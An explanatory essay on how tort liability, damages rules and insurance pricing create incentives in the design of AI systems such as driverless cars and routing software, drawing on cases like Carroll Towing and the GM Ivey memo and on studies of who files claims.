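# How Liability and Insurance Shape What Deployed AI Systems Are Built to Do

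## What a harm costs the firm that causes it

Tort liability is the legal duty, separate from any contract, to pay for harm wrongfully caused to someone. Companies that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) in cars, hospitals, chatbots, benefit offices and hiring departments owe this duty much as railways and drug makers do, and they commonly buy insurance against it. Lawsuits, settlements and insurance premiums turn some of the harm an AI system does into a cost for the company behind it. The people harmed, their families, their health insurers and the state bear the rest.

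When a company cuts its legal bills, it often reduces harm too, since people have no reason to sue over a car that hits nobody. But when injured people rarely claim, cannot prove their case or are awarded little, or when the company can shift the blame to someone else, an engineer can lower the company's costs without making anyone safer, or reject a safety improvement that would have been worth its cost. Most of this incentive predates computers, but evidence of how often it has these effects in deployed AI is patchy.

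### Tort law in outline

In an American tort case, the injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company they blame (the defendant) for damages. Compensatory damages make up for the victim's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish and deter. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* lists three purposes of tort law: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Deterrence is the purpose that affects design, because it works only if companies change what they build before anyone gets hurt.

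In most everyday tort cases, the defendant is liable only if they took less than reasonable care. This is called negligence. A driver who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone is negligent. The same rule already applies to AI companies. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, companies, including the developers of the most advanced AI models, owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not those people are customers.

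Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for a dangerous thing or activity pays for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of injuries from a neighbour's pet tiger and from rubble from someone's dynamite. He wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, including a defective design or warning. The plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective at the sale, and that the defect caused the injury. This is formally strict liability, since the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. But *Automatorts* (2019), a draft paper on accident law and driverless cars by Eric Talley, who teaches law at Columbia University, finds that most US states in effect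 apply a negligence test to product claims. Talley adds that a court can ask whether a human driver's judgements in the moment were careful, whereas the conduct of any automated system follows from choices its designers made earlier, so the court can look for carelessness only in the design.

Under liability insurance, the company pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays claims up to a limit, often including legal costs. This turns a rare and possibly ruinous loss into a regular expense. But the insurer bases the premium on what it expects to pay out in claims and awards, so injuries affect the premium only to the extent that they lead to claims.

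### The bad man and the barge

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would. This man cares nothing for ethics but would rather not pay money or go to jail, so he wants to know only what the courts will do to him. Holmes asked what difference such a man would see between a fine for doing something and a tax on doing it. The bad man would likewise treat the damages he owes for a harm as the price of causing it.

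Holmes warned his audience not to take this for cynicism. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life" and asked his listeners to set morals aside only while learning what the law was. The bad man is therefore a device for prediction, and Holmes gave no evidence that people, let alone companies, usually behave like the bad man.

Courts sometimes weigh costs in a similar way when they decide what counts as reasonable care. The standard statement of this approach is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after two men from a tug carelessly readjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had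 gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank. Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner has to take the precaution if

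B < P × L.

In a crowded wartime harbour, with tugs constantly moving barges, the accident was likely enough that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Lawyers now call the inequality the Hand formula. L stands for the whole injury, whoever bears it, so a company that always followed the formula would make every safety improvement that is worth more to the world than it costs.

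### Five teenagers in the road

When Bryan Casey published *Amoral Machines* in 2017, philosophers and engineers were debating whom a driverless car should save when it cannot save everyone, and many wanted to programme cars with explicit moral rules. Casey replied that profit-seeking companies would build robots to act like Holmes's bad man. The companies would minimise "justiciable" harm, the legal scholar Margo Schlanger's term for harm that a court can make them pay for, and disregard any other harm.

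In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball out from behind parked cars and into the road, in front of a driverless car carrying one passenger. The car cannot stop. It can hit the five, or swerve so hard that it overturns and injures the passenger. Under strict liability, the company pays for whomever the car injures. One payout is cheaper than five, so the car should swerve. Casey then changes the law but keeps the moral facts the same. Under contributory negligence, which bars victims from any payment if their own carelessness helped cause the accident, the teenagers get nothing because they ran into the road. Hitting them costs the company nothing and swerving costs it one payout, so the car should drive on.

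The example relies on contributory negligence, which has become rare. Talley counts only a handful of US states that keep it, including Alabama, Maryland and Virginia. A few others, including California and New York, use pure comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Most states use a modified version, which makes the same reduction but pays nothing if the victim's share exceeds a cut-off, usually around half. Suppose that each injury would cost $1 million to compensate, that the company owes its passenger full compensation, and that a court would put 60% of the fault for each teenager's injury on that teenager.

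| Rule | Company pays if the car hits the five | Company pays if it swerves | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, victim's fault ignored | $5 million | $1 million | Swerve |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $1 million | Hit the five |
| Pure comparative negligence | $2 million | $1 million | Swerve |
| Modified comparative negligence | $0 | $1 million | Hit the five |

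Casey's uncomfortable answer therefore still holds in most of the country if a court would put more than half of the blame on the victims. Under the pure comparative rule, it holds only if the court would put more than 80% of the blame on them.

No public document shows a car making this calculation in the half-second before a crash, and Casey conceded that the technology of 2017 could not support such "bad man" algorithms. He expected companies to have more reason to build them as they became feasible. The more realistic form of his argument concerns design decisions, which engineers have time to discuss with a lawyer.

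### The sum a firm does

Expected liability is what a firm can expect to pay for a harm. It depends on five quantities: the number of injuries the firm expects (N), the chance that an injured person makes a claim (c), the chance that the firm has to pay on a claim (w), the amount it pays when it does (D) and the cost of defending each claim (K).

Expected liability = N × c × (w × D + K)

Take an invented company that could change its software for $3 million a year and so prevent two injuries a year. Each injury is a loss of $2.5 million to society, counting care, lost work, pain and everything else. The change prevents $5 million of harm for $3 million, and under the Hand formula the company ought to make it. Now suppose that half of the injured people claim, that the company has to pay on 70% of claims, that the average payment is $1.2 million and that each claim costs $100,000 to defend.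 The company's saving is

2 × 0.5 × (0.7 × $1.2 million + $0.1 million) = $0.94 million.

A company that considers only its own finances will keep the $3 million and accept the injuries, because it bears about 19 cents of each dollar of harm it causes.

Correcting any one of these figures would not change the company's decision. The change would save it $1.88 million if every injured person claimed, $1.3 million if it lost every claim it faced, or $1.85 million if payments rose to the full $2.5 million. Even if everyone claimed and won $1.2 million, the saving would be $2.6 million and the company would still decline. The saving exceeds $3 million only if every victim claims and payments rise to the full amount, and it does so even if the company pays nothing on three claims in ten. Because the discounts multiply, an incentive can be badly wrong although no single part of the legal system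 looks broken.

One of those discounts is deliberate. Compensatory damages replace what the victim or the family lost, and in a fatal case much of that is earnings. Economists value safety measures with a different number, the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Kip Viscusi (2015) gives the example of 10,000 workers who each earn an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death. Together they receive $9.1 million for each expected death, the figure the US Department of Transportation was using when he wrote. The value of a statistical life is roughly ten times a worker's lifetime earnings, so a company that prices deaths by court awards will spend too little on safety even if every family sues and wins. It will spend even less where the likely victims earn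 little.

A firm can also pay too much. Jurors see the injured plaintiff, who is "a person, not a probability", as Judge Frank Easterbrook put it in a line Viscusi quotes, but they don't see the people the same design protected. Punitive damages in car cases have sometimes exceeded $100 million with little connection to the number of lives at stake. A company may therefore pay nothing for nine injuries and an enormous sum for the tenth. Even if its average payment happened to match the average harm, an engineer could learn little from it about the value of a given precaution.

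### Three ways into a design

Expected liability can enter an AI system through its objective, the quantity engineers build or tune the system to increase or reduce. The transport researcher Noah Goodall, whom Casey quotes, has described how an automated car might weigh its options. It gives every possible outcome a likelihood and a positive or negative value, multiplies the two and adds up the results, which is close to the Hand formula. The result depends on who sets the values. If they measure injury, five broken legs count five times as much as one. If they measure the company's costs, a broken leg may count for nothing when a court would blame the injured person. No public document shows a deployed system with a term for the firm's liability in its objective. A system could acquire something like it without an explicit term, for instance if engineers trained it on past claims payments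 as their measure of harm.

A cost can also enter a system's design as a constraint, a limit the system may not cross, or as a threshold, the score above which it acts. Casey's example is a Tesla update of December 2016, which held Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, to the posted speed limit on undivided roads. He read this as profit prevailing over ethics, because in his view Tesla's engineers looked up the law and did not ask which speed was morally right. The example doesn't establish that motive, since speed limits exist for safety and an engineer who cared only about pedestrians might have chosen the same rule.

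Suppose the invented company's software can ask a human to check a doubtful case, and that each check costs $5,000 and always prevents the injury. Given the full loss of $2.5 million, the company should call the human whenever the risk of injury is above 0.2%. But an injury costs the company itself only $470,000 on average, so a check saves it money only when the risk is above about 1.1%. If the company counts only its own costs, every case between the two thresholds goes unchecked. This can happen without anyone at the company mentioning a lawsuit, as long as someone in finance supplies $470,000 as the cost of an error.

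Defaults, meaning what a system does unless someone changes it, give a firm a cheaper way to reduce what it pays for harm, because they can do so without reducing the number of injuries. Many systems leave the last step to a person by default. For example, a driver has to watch the road, a doctor has to confirm a recommendation, or a claims clerk has to press a button. This prevents harm if the person can catch the machine's mistakes. If they don't have the time or information to do so, the same design still gives the company someone else to blame, which lowers w, the chance that the company has to pay.

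### A manufacturer that wrote the sum down

The best-known written calculation of what a harm costs the firm that causes it is a two-page memo from General Motors (GM). Edward Ivey, a fuel-systems engineer at GM's Oldsmobile division, wrote it in June 1973 about people who burned to death after crashes. He assumed at most 500 such deaths a year in GM cars, a value of $200,000 for each, and 41 million GM cars on American roads. Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo* reproduces the text.

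500 × $200,000 ÷ 41,000,000 = $2.44

Ivey calculated that the deaths were costing General Motors $2.40 per car. About 11% of the cars on the road were from the current model year, so he attributed 55 deaths to new cars. Since GM built 5 million cars a year, he estimated that preventing these fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. He added that a human life is "really beyond value, subjectively", and that no car with flammable fuel could be safe from fire in every accident.

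The memo's calculation is cruder than the expected liability formula. Ivey counted a $200,000 cost to GM for every death, with no discount for families who never sued or who lost, and he left out legal fees. It is unclear what the $200,000 represented. According to Jalopnik, he took it from a government study, while Viscusi likens it to the court awards that Ford used in its own analysis of fuel fires in the same period.

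In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu after a drunk driver hit it from behind. Their lawyers argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, at a cost of $8.59 per car. By Ivey's estimate, the change was worth only $2.20 per car to GM. Viscusi redid Ivey's calculation with a value of $7 million per life, the usual estimate around the time of the trial, and got $77 per car. Whether the change was worth making therefore depended on whether a death was valued by the company's loss or by everyone's.

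Both versions also count only the 55 deaths from a single year, although a better-placed tank protects people for as long as the car is on the road. If the change prevented all of these deaths each year, it would pay for itself in about four years even at $200,000 a life, so a company can get this calculation wrong even by its own standards.

It is unclear whether GM based any decision on the memo. The memo makes no recommendation and records no decision, although Jalopnik writes that managers judged $2.20 too expensive. GM maintained in court that it had not asked for the analysis, and Ivey testified repeatedly that he could not recall why he had written it. Mother Jones' *Side-Saddle Madness* (1998) reported on documents that a Florida judge had just ordered GM's lawyers to hand over. In one interview note, a GM lawyer recorded Ivey as saying that he wrote the memo "for Oldsmobile management"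 and had probably sent it to five or six named managers and engineers. The notes make it likely that someone at GM wanted the number, but they do not show that it determined the design of a fuel tank.

Juries differed over punitive damages. The jury in the Malibu case awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Ivey also testified in a case about an Oldsmobile station wagon, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Kelley Uustal (2024). The jury in that case awarded the family a large sum in compensation but no punitive damages, and Florida's District Court of Appeal upheld the result in *General Motors Corp. v. McGee* (2002).

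Viscusi tested the reaction on almost 700 people eligible for jury service. He gave them versions of a case in which a carmaker had decided against a safer electrical system that would have cost $4 million for each life saved. When the company had done no analysis, 85% favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When it had weighed the cost against lives valued at $800,000, the level of the court award, the median rose to $3.5 million. When it had used the government's much higher value of $3 million, the median rose to $10 million. Viscusi suspects that respondents took the company's figure as a minimum and went above it. Reading a short scenario is very different from sitting through a trial, but a company lawyer would still conclude from these results that doing such an analysis exposes the company to larger awards.

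Companies do seem to have become wary of putting safety risks in writing. A GM memo released after a later scandal told staff to keep words such as "defect", "safety" and "problem" out of their reports. Viscusi could find no recent risk analysis by the company of the kind it used to write, and he suggests fear of the courtroom as a reasonable hypothesis for why. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the same fear to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. Anyone looking for liability's influence on the design of an AI system should therefore not expect to find a memo about it. The absence of such memos is weak evidence that developers don't calculate what liability would cost them, and no evidence that they do.

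### What else moves a firm

Casey called his account of the five teenagers a necessary oversimplification. In a footnote he listed factors it leaves out, including insurance, legal and administrative costs, the limits of the technology, poor information, incompetence, managers whose interests differ from the company's, the psychology of customers, bad press, and uncertainty about what judges and regulators will do. He argued that these factors would make the robots' pursuit of profit "more nuanced" but would not make the robots more ethical.

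He may be right about bad press. In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's driverless cars would save the people inside even if that endangered pedestrians. Within days, without a court order, the company said that he had been misquoted and that it wanted the highest possible safety for all road users. But fear for a reputation can also work against safety. In a case over a faulty door latch, the plaintiff's lawyers accused Chrysler of calculating that admitting the problem would cost more in publicity and lost sales than hiding it and fighting the lawsuits. That was one side's allegation, but the logic is sound, because a harm brings bad press only if people hear about it.

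Customers will pay for safety, and Viscusi cites evidence that safer cars sell for more. This gives firms a reason to make products safer when buyers can see the risk and bear it themselves. But a pedestrian hit by a car, or a person whose benefits an algorithm stops, did not choose the product and had no chance to pay for a safer one.

Regulators can require a safety measure whether or not it would save the company money. American regulators use the full value of a statistical life when they set vehicle rules, so in principle the rules account for the losses that tort law leaves out. But the penalties for breaking them have fallen short of that value. For years GM failed to report a faulty ignition switch that could cut a car's power and disable its airbags. GM attributed thirteen deaths to the switch. At $9.1 million each, those deaths come to $118 million. The regulator imposed the largest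 fine the law allowed, $35 million.

Professional conscience is the hardest of these forces to measure. Ivey's two reservations didn't change his calculations, though he evidently felt he had to write them down. Ronald Elwell, a retired GM engineer, went further and repeatedly testified against the company in fuel tank cases, and GM made an agreement with him to keep him quiet. An engineer who refuses to sign off a design, or who talks about it later, can stop a plan that looks worthwhile in the company's accounts, but this happens too rarely to rely on.

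If fines, headlines, lost customers and rebellious engineers all count as costs, Casey's theory can explain almost any behaviour and so predicts very little. Its most useful prediction is a narrow one, that a company will spend less on preventing a harm that will bring neither a claim nor any of these other troubles. GM's ignition switch shows how loosely even that holds, since a company that competently minimised its own costs would have changed the part. In 2005 a GM manager put the price of the change at 90 cents a car, plus $400,000 for machinery. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It did not order one until 2014, when its recalls for this and other defects cost it $4.1 billion.

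## Whose injuries cost the firm less

A firm's expected liability for an injury depends partly on how likely the injured person is to make a claim and how much the firm pays if it loses. Both tend to be lower when the victim is poor, old or out of work, so the same injury from the same machine can cost the firm very different amounts depending on who is hurt.

### Who makes a claim

The best evidence on claiming comes from hospitals, whose records let researchers count injuries that patients never took to a lawyer. The Harvard Medical Practice Study randomly sampled 31,429 patients from New York hospitals in 1984. Doctors read the records and judged whether medical care had injured the patient and whether negligence was to blame. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the same records with malpractice claims from across the state. They found 280 patients with injuries caused by negligence,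 of whom 8 had made a claim. After they weighted the sample to represent the whole state, the claim rate was 1.53%.

New York had many lawyers and lawsuits, so it might have been unusual. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the study in two less litigious states, using 14,700 records from 1992. They found 161 negligent injuries, and four of the patients (2.5%) had made a claim. Among patients left with a significant or major disability, the figure was still only 3.8%.

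These numbers are old, and they probably understate how often people claim after a car crash. A pedestrian hit by a car knows the cause of her injury, but a patient who gets worse in hospital may never learn that anyone made a mistake. When software fails to raise an alarm about a patient, the failure is at least as hard to notice as a doctor's. At a claim rate of 2.5% instead of 50%, the hypothetical company in the previous section would save only $47,000 a year by making its software safer, less than one cent for each dollar of harm prevented.

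In *Do the Poor Sue More?*, Burstin, Johnson and colleagues (1993) used the New York records to find out who made claims. They matched each of 51 claimants with five patients who had similar injuries but had not claimed. A poor patient's odds of claiming were about a fifth of a better-off patient's, and an uninsured patient's were about a tenth of an insured patient's. These estimates are rough because there were so few claimants. For poor patients, the data fit any odds ratio between 0.03 and 0.8. They found no separate effect of race or gender.

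Studdert and colleagues made a similar comparison in Colorado between 109 patients who had suffered a negligent injury but made no claim and 256 patients who had made a claim. Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65.

| | Negligent injury, no claim | Made a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 60 | 41 |
| Median household income | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| On Medicare | 58% | 16% |
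| Private or other insurance | 26% | 69% |
| Minor disability only | 47% | 18% |

When the researchers allowed for all of these factors at once, patients were still clearly less likely to claim if they were over 75, on Medicare, or on Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes. Patients with low incomes also appeared less likely to claim, but chance could explain that result, and the researchers had to estimate incomes from patients' ages and postcodes. A later review of medical and social research, reported by Medical Xpress (2012), also concluded that poor patients sue less.

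Some doctors believe the opposite, which makes some of them reluctant to treat poor patients. A firm responds to the liability it expects, so a false belief can cancel or reverse the incentive. A false belief would not offer that protection if the firm used a model trained on claims records, because the model would pick up the real pattern whatever its developers believed.

According to *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, a patient with a negligent injury is on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as a patient without one. In the Utah and Colorado records, the ratio is about 26. But negligent injuries are rare, so 14 of the 18 claims in those records came from patients whose care the reviewers did not consider negligent. If the hospitals had halved their negligent injuries, they could have expected about 16 claims instead of 18, a difference they would hardly have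 noticed from their legal bills alone.

### Which cases a lawyer will take

In the United States, injured people usually pay their lawyers a contingency fee, which is a share of the award if the case succeeds and nothing if it fails. This lets people sue who can't afford an hourly rate, but lawyers have to choose cases by their likely return. Studdert and colleagues suspect this is a large part of why the old and the poor so rarely claim. Lost income makes up much of a typical malpractice award, so a client with a good salary is worth more to the lawyer than a pensioner with the same injury.

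Suppose a lawyer takes a third of any award, wins half of her cases and spends $100,000 on experts and her own time to bring each one to trial. She breaks even at an award of $600,000, since half of a third of that is $100,000. A victim with a strong case worth $400,000 will struggle to find a lawyer. Legal aid is unlikely to help, because federal law bars legal aid lawyers from taking cases that could earn a fee, except in special circumstances.

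The size of the award therefore affects the firm's expected liability in two ways, because it sets what the firm pays on a claim and helps determine whether the injured person brings one. A modest difference in what two people could win can mean that only one of them sues.

### What an injury is worth in court

To calculate lost earnings, an expert estimates what the victim would have earned each year and multiplies it by the years of work lost to the injury. For an adult with a steady job, the expert can start from a payslip. A child has no earnings record, so American courts and experts often use statistical averages, many of them broken down by race and sex, according to the law review site Jotwell.

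*Torts and Discrimination*, by the law professors Avraham and Yuracko (2017), identifies three kinds of table, covering wages, life expectancy and the number of years a person is likely to work. Gaps in wages and in working years multiply. In an invented example, two children have the same brain injury, and the tables give one of them $60,000 a year for 38 years and the other $42,000 a year for 33 years. Before any adjustment for interest, the first child has lost $2.28 million and the second $1.39 million, or 39% less. But the life expectancy tables raise women's awards for future medical care and pain, because women live longer than men.

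It is less certain how far this shows up in real verdicts. *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient* (Avraham 2015), an earlier draft of the article, cites a RAND study of 9,000 jury trials in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979, in which Black plaintiffs received about three quarters of what comparable white plaintiffs did. Avraham concedes that the evidence on race is thin and mixed. In awards from the 1960s, men received 6% more than the average for their injuries and losses, and women 2% less. In experiments, mock jurors valuing a man's death thought about pay rises and inflation, while those valuing a woman's tended to pick a number that seemed fair, which suggests one reason for the difference.

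Some courts have refused to use such tables. In *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), a federal judge rejected race-based statistics, and the fund that compensated victims of the September 11 attacks did not use them either. Yuracko and Avraham argue in *Valuing black lives* that race-based tables are unconstitutional. Since 2020, California's Civil Code has barred courts from reducing an award for lost earnings because of the victim's race, ethnicity or gender. But experts elsewhere still usually relied on race- and sex-based tables in 2021, according to *Stop Using Race and Sex-Based Data to Calculate Personal Injury Damages*, a post on the law professors' blog The Faculty Lounge. European courts do not set damages by race.

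Even a complete ban would leave most of the gap in damages between rich and poor adults. A surgeon who can no longer work loses more income than a cleaner in the same position, so a court that compensates both in full will award the surgeon more.

Awards for pain and suffering don't depend on salary, so they used to narrow the gap between what high and low earners received. Most states now cap them in malpractice cases. Suppose a surgeon and a retired cleaner suffer the same injury, each with $200,000 in medical costs and $500,000 for pain and suffering, and the surgeon also loses $900,000 in earnings. If the state caps pain and suffering at $250,000, the surgeon's award falls by about 16%, from $1.6 million to $1.35 million, and the cleaner's falls by about 36%, from $700,000 to $450,000.

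| | Without the cap | With the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | $1.6 million | $1.35 million | 16% |
| Retired cleaner | $700,000 | $450,000 | 36% |

The cap reduces the compensation each of them can claim by $250,000. The cleaner may end up with nothing, because the case is now worth less than the $600,000 at which the hypothetical lawyer breaks even. In *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform* (2004), the law professor Lucinda Finley used that phrase for women, children and the elderly because more of their compensation tends to come from the part that caps restrict.

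### The cheaper route

Each day, a delivery company's routing software sends a van along either Route A, through a wealthy district, or Route B, through a poor one. For simplicity, suppose that each crash injures one person, every claim succeeds and legal costs are zero.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes a year | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Chance of a claim | 60% | 30% |
| Payment on a claim | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
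| Expected liability a year | $9,000 | $2,160 |

Route B injures 20% more people than Route A but costs the company 76% less. It would remain cheaper until it had five times as many crashes as Route A.

Either difference between the districts is enough on its own to make the more dangerous road cheaper. If everyone in both districts claimed, Route A would cost $15,000 and Route B $7,200. If payments were equal at $1.5 million but claim rates were unchanged, Route A would cost $9,000 and Route B $5,400. Route A, the safer road, is cheaper only if both differences are removed, at $9,000 against $10,800 for Route B.

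In a similar example from Avraham, FedEx would have a reason to drive more slowly in white neighbourhoods, where its expected liability is higher, and a reason to send more trucks through Black neighbourhoods, where driving fast costs it less. Courts would hold its drivers to the same standard of care everywhere. Avraham thinks the rerouting would probably be legal.

Conventional economic analysis of law tends to support this, which embarrasses Avraham. If lost earnings are a real loss, then a crash that destroys less of them does less damage, and a company that steers its risks accordingly lowers the total cost of accidents. Regulators would object that wages understate the value of a life. But even supporters of the argument should accept that it justifies, at most, the difference in payments. A victim who doesn't claim has suffered just as much as one who does, so the difference between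 60% and 30% measures access to a lawyer rather than harm.

### Would a firm do it?

The saving in the example is $6,840 a year, or less than $19 a day. A detour that takes half an hour of a driver's time and a little more fuel would cost about as much. For most deliveries, distance and traffic will determine the route, and liability could matter only when roads are otherwise equally good.

A company making such choices also risks getting caught. With 1,000 of them, it would save $6.84 million a year and cause two more crashes. A 7% yearly chance of a $100 million punitive award would cancel that saving, even before counting lost customers. Viscusi's mock jurors punished a carmaker merely for putting a price on lives. They would presumably be harsher on a company that priced lives lower in some neighbourhoods than in others.

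That deterrent works best against a company that knows whom its software puts at risk. An engineer could estimate the cost of a crash on each street by averaging past claims payments, then build those estimates into routing software. The code would not mention race or income, and the engineer might consider it a safety feature. The software would still favour streets where injured people rarely sue, and an outsider could discover this only by comparing the routes with records of injuries rather than claims.

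No public document shows a delivery or driverless taxi company choosing roads this way. Avraham looked for signs of similar behaviour in older industries and found harm concentrated where awards are low. Hospitals that treated more minority patients had more negligent injuries, polluting plants were disproportionately in poor minority communities, and most American children with lead poisoning were poor and Black or Latino. He admits that no leaked memo confirms that companies in these industries calculated what the victims would cost. All three patterns also have other explanations, including underfunded hospitals, cheap land and old houses, so one would expect to see them whether or not firms targeted people whose injuries would cost less.

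His opening example seems the most useful for judging an AI system. A bus company has some new, safe buses and some old ones, and some of its drivers are good while others are inexperienced. It can cut its expected liability, without preventing any accidents, by sending the good drivers and safe buses to white boys' schools. A driverless taxi operator faces the same kind of choice when it decides which districts get its newest vehicles or the most attention from its remote staff. So does anyone who decides which customers to accept or which benefit claims to contest. Firms making these decisions often have data that predict who will sue.

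### What a car can tell about the people around it

The argument is much weaker when applied to the design of the car itself. A company normally runs one version of its driving software across a fleet, so an improvement to the brakes or cameras protects everyone near its cars. Its lawyers would value that improvement using the average cost of compensating victims, rich and poor. That average may be too low, but it doesn't single anyone out, and the car has no data on a pedestrian's income.

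A driverless car can detect whether a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet. In *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), the lawyer Jeffrey Gurney considered a car that has to hit either a rider with a helmet or a rider without one. The helmeted rider would probably be hurt less, so a car that minimised either injury or damages would hit him, in effect penalising him for his precaution. But the two objectives can lead to different choices once a court considers fault. Suppose the helmeted rider's injuries would cost $400,000 and the other rider's $1 million. If a court would assign the unhelmeted rider more than 60% of the blame for his worse injuries, hitting him would cost the firm less, though it would do more harm. In the many states where victims who bear more than about half of the fault recover nothing, it could cost the firm nothing. As with Casey's five teenagers, no public document shows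 a car making this choice.

Cars detect some pedestrians better than others, but this does not establish a connection with what injuring those pedestrians would cost the firm. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested object detectors on American street photographs and found precision 4 to 10 percentage points lower for people with darker skin. Their main test set had only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and they calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000.

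The skin-tone result has not held up well. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on images whose skin-tone labels matched the set Wilson's team had made for its training images. The detectors missed 29.7% of people with darker skin and 30.2% of people with lighter skin, a difference that chance could explain. The gap by age was far larger. The detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did significantly worse on children. At night, their miss rate was also about three percentage points higher for women than for men. Li and colleagues consider children's smaller size in photographs a likely reason for the age gap. The four datasets contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults.

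More recently, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested how posture affects detection, using eight detectors and almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors did worse on people standing with their legs together, people with straight arms, and people seen from the side, who are often the ones crossing the road. The detector that missed the fewest people overall also had the smallest gaps between postures.

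None of this points to liability as the cause. These were research detectors, and the academics who tested them faced no lawsuits from the people in the photographs. Small figures and unbalanced training data explain most of what they found, and courts do not base damages on the angle of a person's elbow. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's also use lidar and radar, so miss rates from single photographs are a poor guide to how often a real car would fail to detect a child. Liability could matter later, when a company that knows about a gap decides how much to spend on closing it. If it bases that decision on expected awards, it may give less weight to a child with no earnings record than to an adult with a salary, although a jury's sympathy could easily have the opposite effect.

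Language models complicate the claim that a car can't see income. Some researchers want to use general-purpose models to make driving decisions because they already have a kind of common sense about roads. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four such models written descriptions of 3,157 street scenes with someone about to cross. They changed only the description of the pedestrian and asked whether the car should stop.

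Qwen-3, the least even-handed model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the description left out gender, 61% when it called the pedestrian female, and 10% when it called the pedestrian paralysed. GPT-4o stopped almost every time, and most of the differences in how it treated groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Stated wealth also affected some of the decisions. In a separate test, models that read images estimated each pedestrian's characteristics, including wealth, from photographs. One model stopped for 7% of the people it classified as having the fairest skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin.

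These were laboratory tests, mostly of small models, and none of the models was driving a car. Their biases presumably came from the text and images they had learned from, since nobody had trained them on the cost of an injury. But the tests weaken one of the better reasons for thinking that a car must treat everyone alike. A model that can guess who is poor could also learn what poor people's injuries cost, if a developer trained it on claims payments. Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal characteristics from the model's input, and on average their models stopped more often without this information.

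### Who pays for the expensive victims

A company that treats everyone identically can still move money from poorer customers to richer ones through its prices. Suppose a driverless taxi service has equal numbers of richer and poorer passengers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury in a year. With the claim rates and payments from the routing example, an injured richer passenger costs the company $900,000 on average and an injured poorer one $180,000. The company's expected injury cost is therefore $90 a year for each richer passenger and $18 for each poorer one.

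The company, or its insurer, will rarely set prices by what a passenger might win in court. If it spreads the cost evenly, each passenger pays $54 a year. The poorer passenger's right to compensation is worth only $18 to her, and the other $36 she pays helps fund the richer passenger's. Fares also cover compensation for pedestrians the taxis hit, which adds to the transfer because wealthy pedestrians collect more.

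The size of the real transfer depends on who buys the service and who gets hurt, and it might be small next to the price of a ride. Improving safety would not eliminate it, since fewer injuries would shrink both amounts in proportion. If poorer passengers claimed as often and received as much as richer ones, the transfer would disappear, because everyone would pay $90 for cover worth $90.

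## How insurers price AI and what they demand

An insurer that covers an AI system has to predict what the policyholder will owe, charge enough to pay it, and decide what to require of the policyholder. These requirements can change how the system is designed, because a company has a reason to adopt a safety measure before anyone gets hurt if the measure lowers its premium or is a condition of cover. But insurers pay for claims rather than harm, so they start from the same figure as the company they insure, which is lower than the full cost of the harm.

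### From expected claims to a premium

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. For the invented company from the first section, an insurer can expect one claim a year, at an average cost of $940,000 including legal fees. The insurer also has to pay staff and brokers, hold capital against a bad year and make a profit. If all of that takes 30% of the premium, it has to charge

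$0.94 million ÷ (1 − 0.30) = $1.34 million.

The insurer then sets a limit, the most it will pay, and a deductible, the part of each payment that the company covers itself. The company has to pay on 70% of claims, so with a deductible of $200,000 it would expect to cover $140,000 a year, and the premium would fall to $1.14 million. Finally, the insurer attaches conditions, such as keeping a record of every software change, and exclusions, which are kinds of loss it won't cover.

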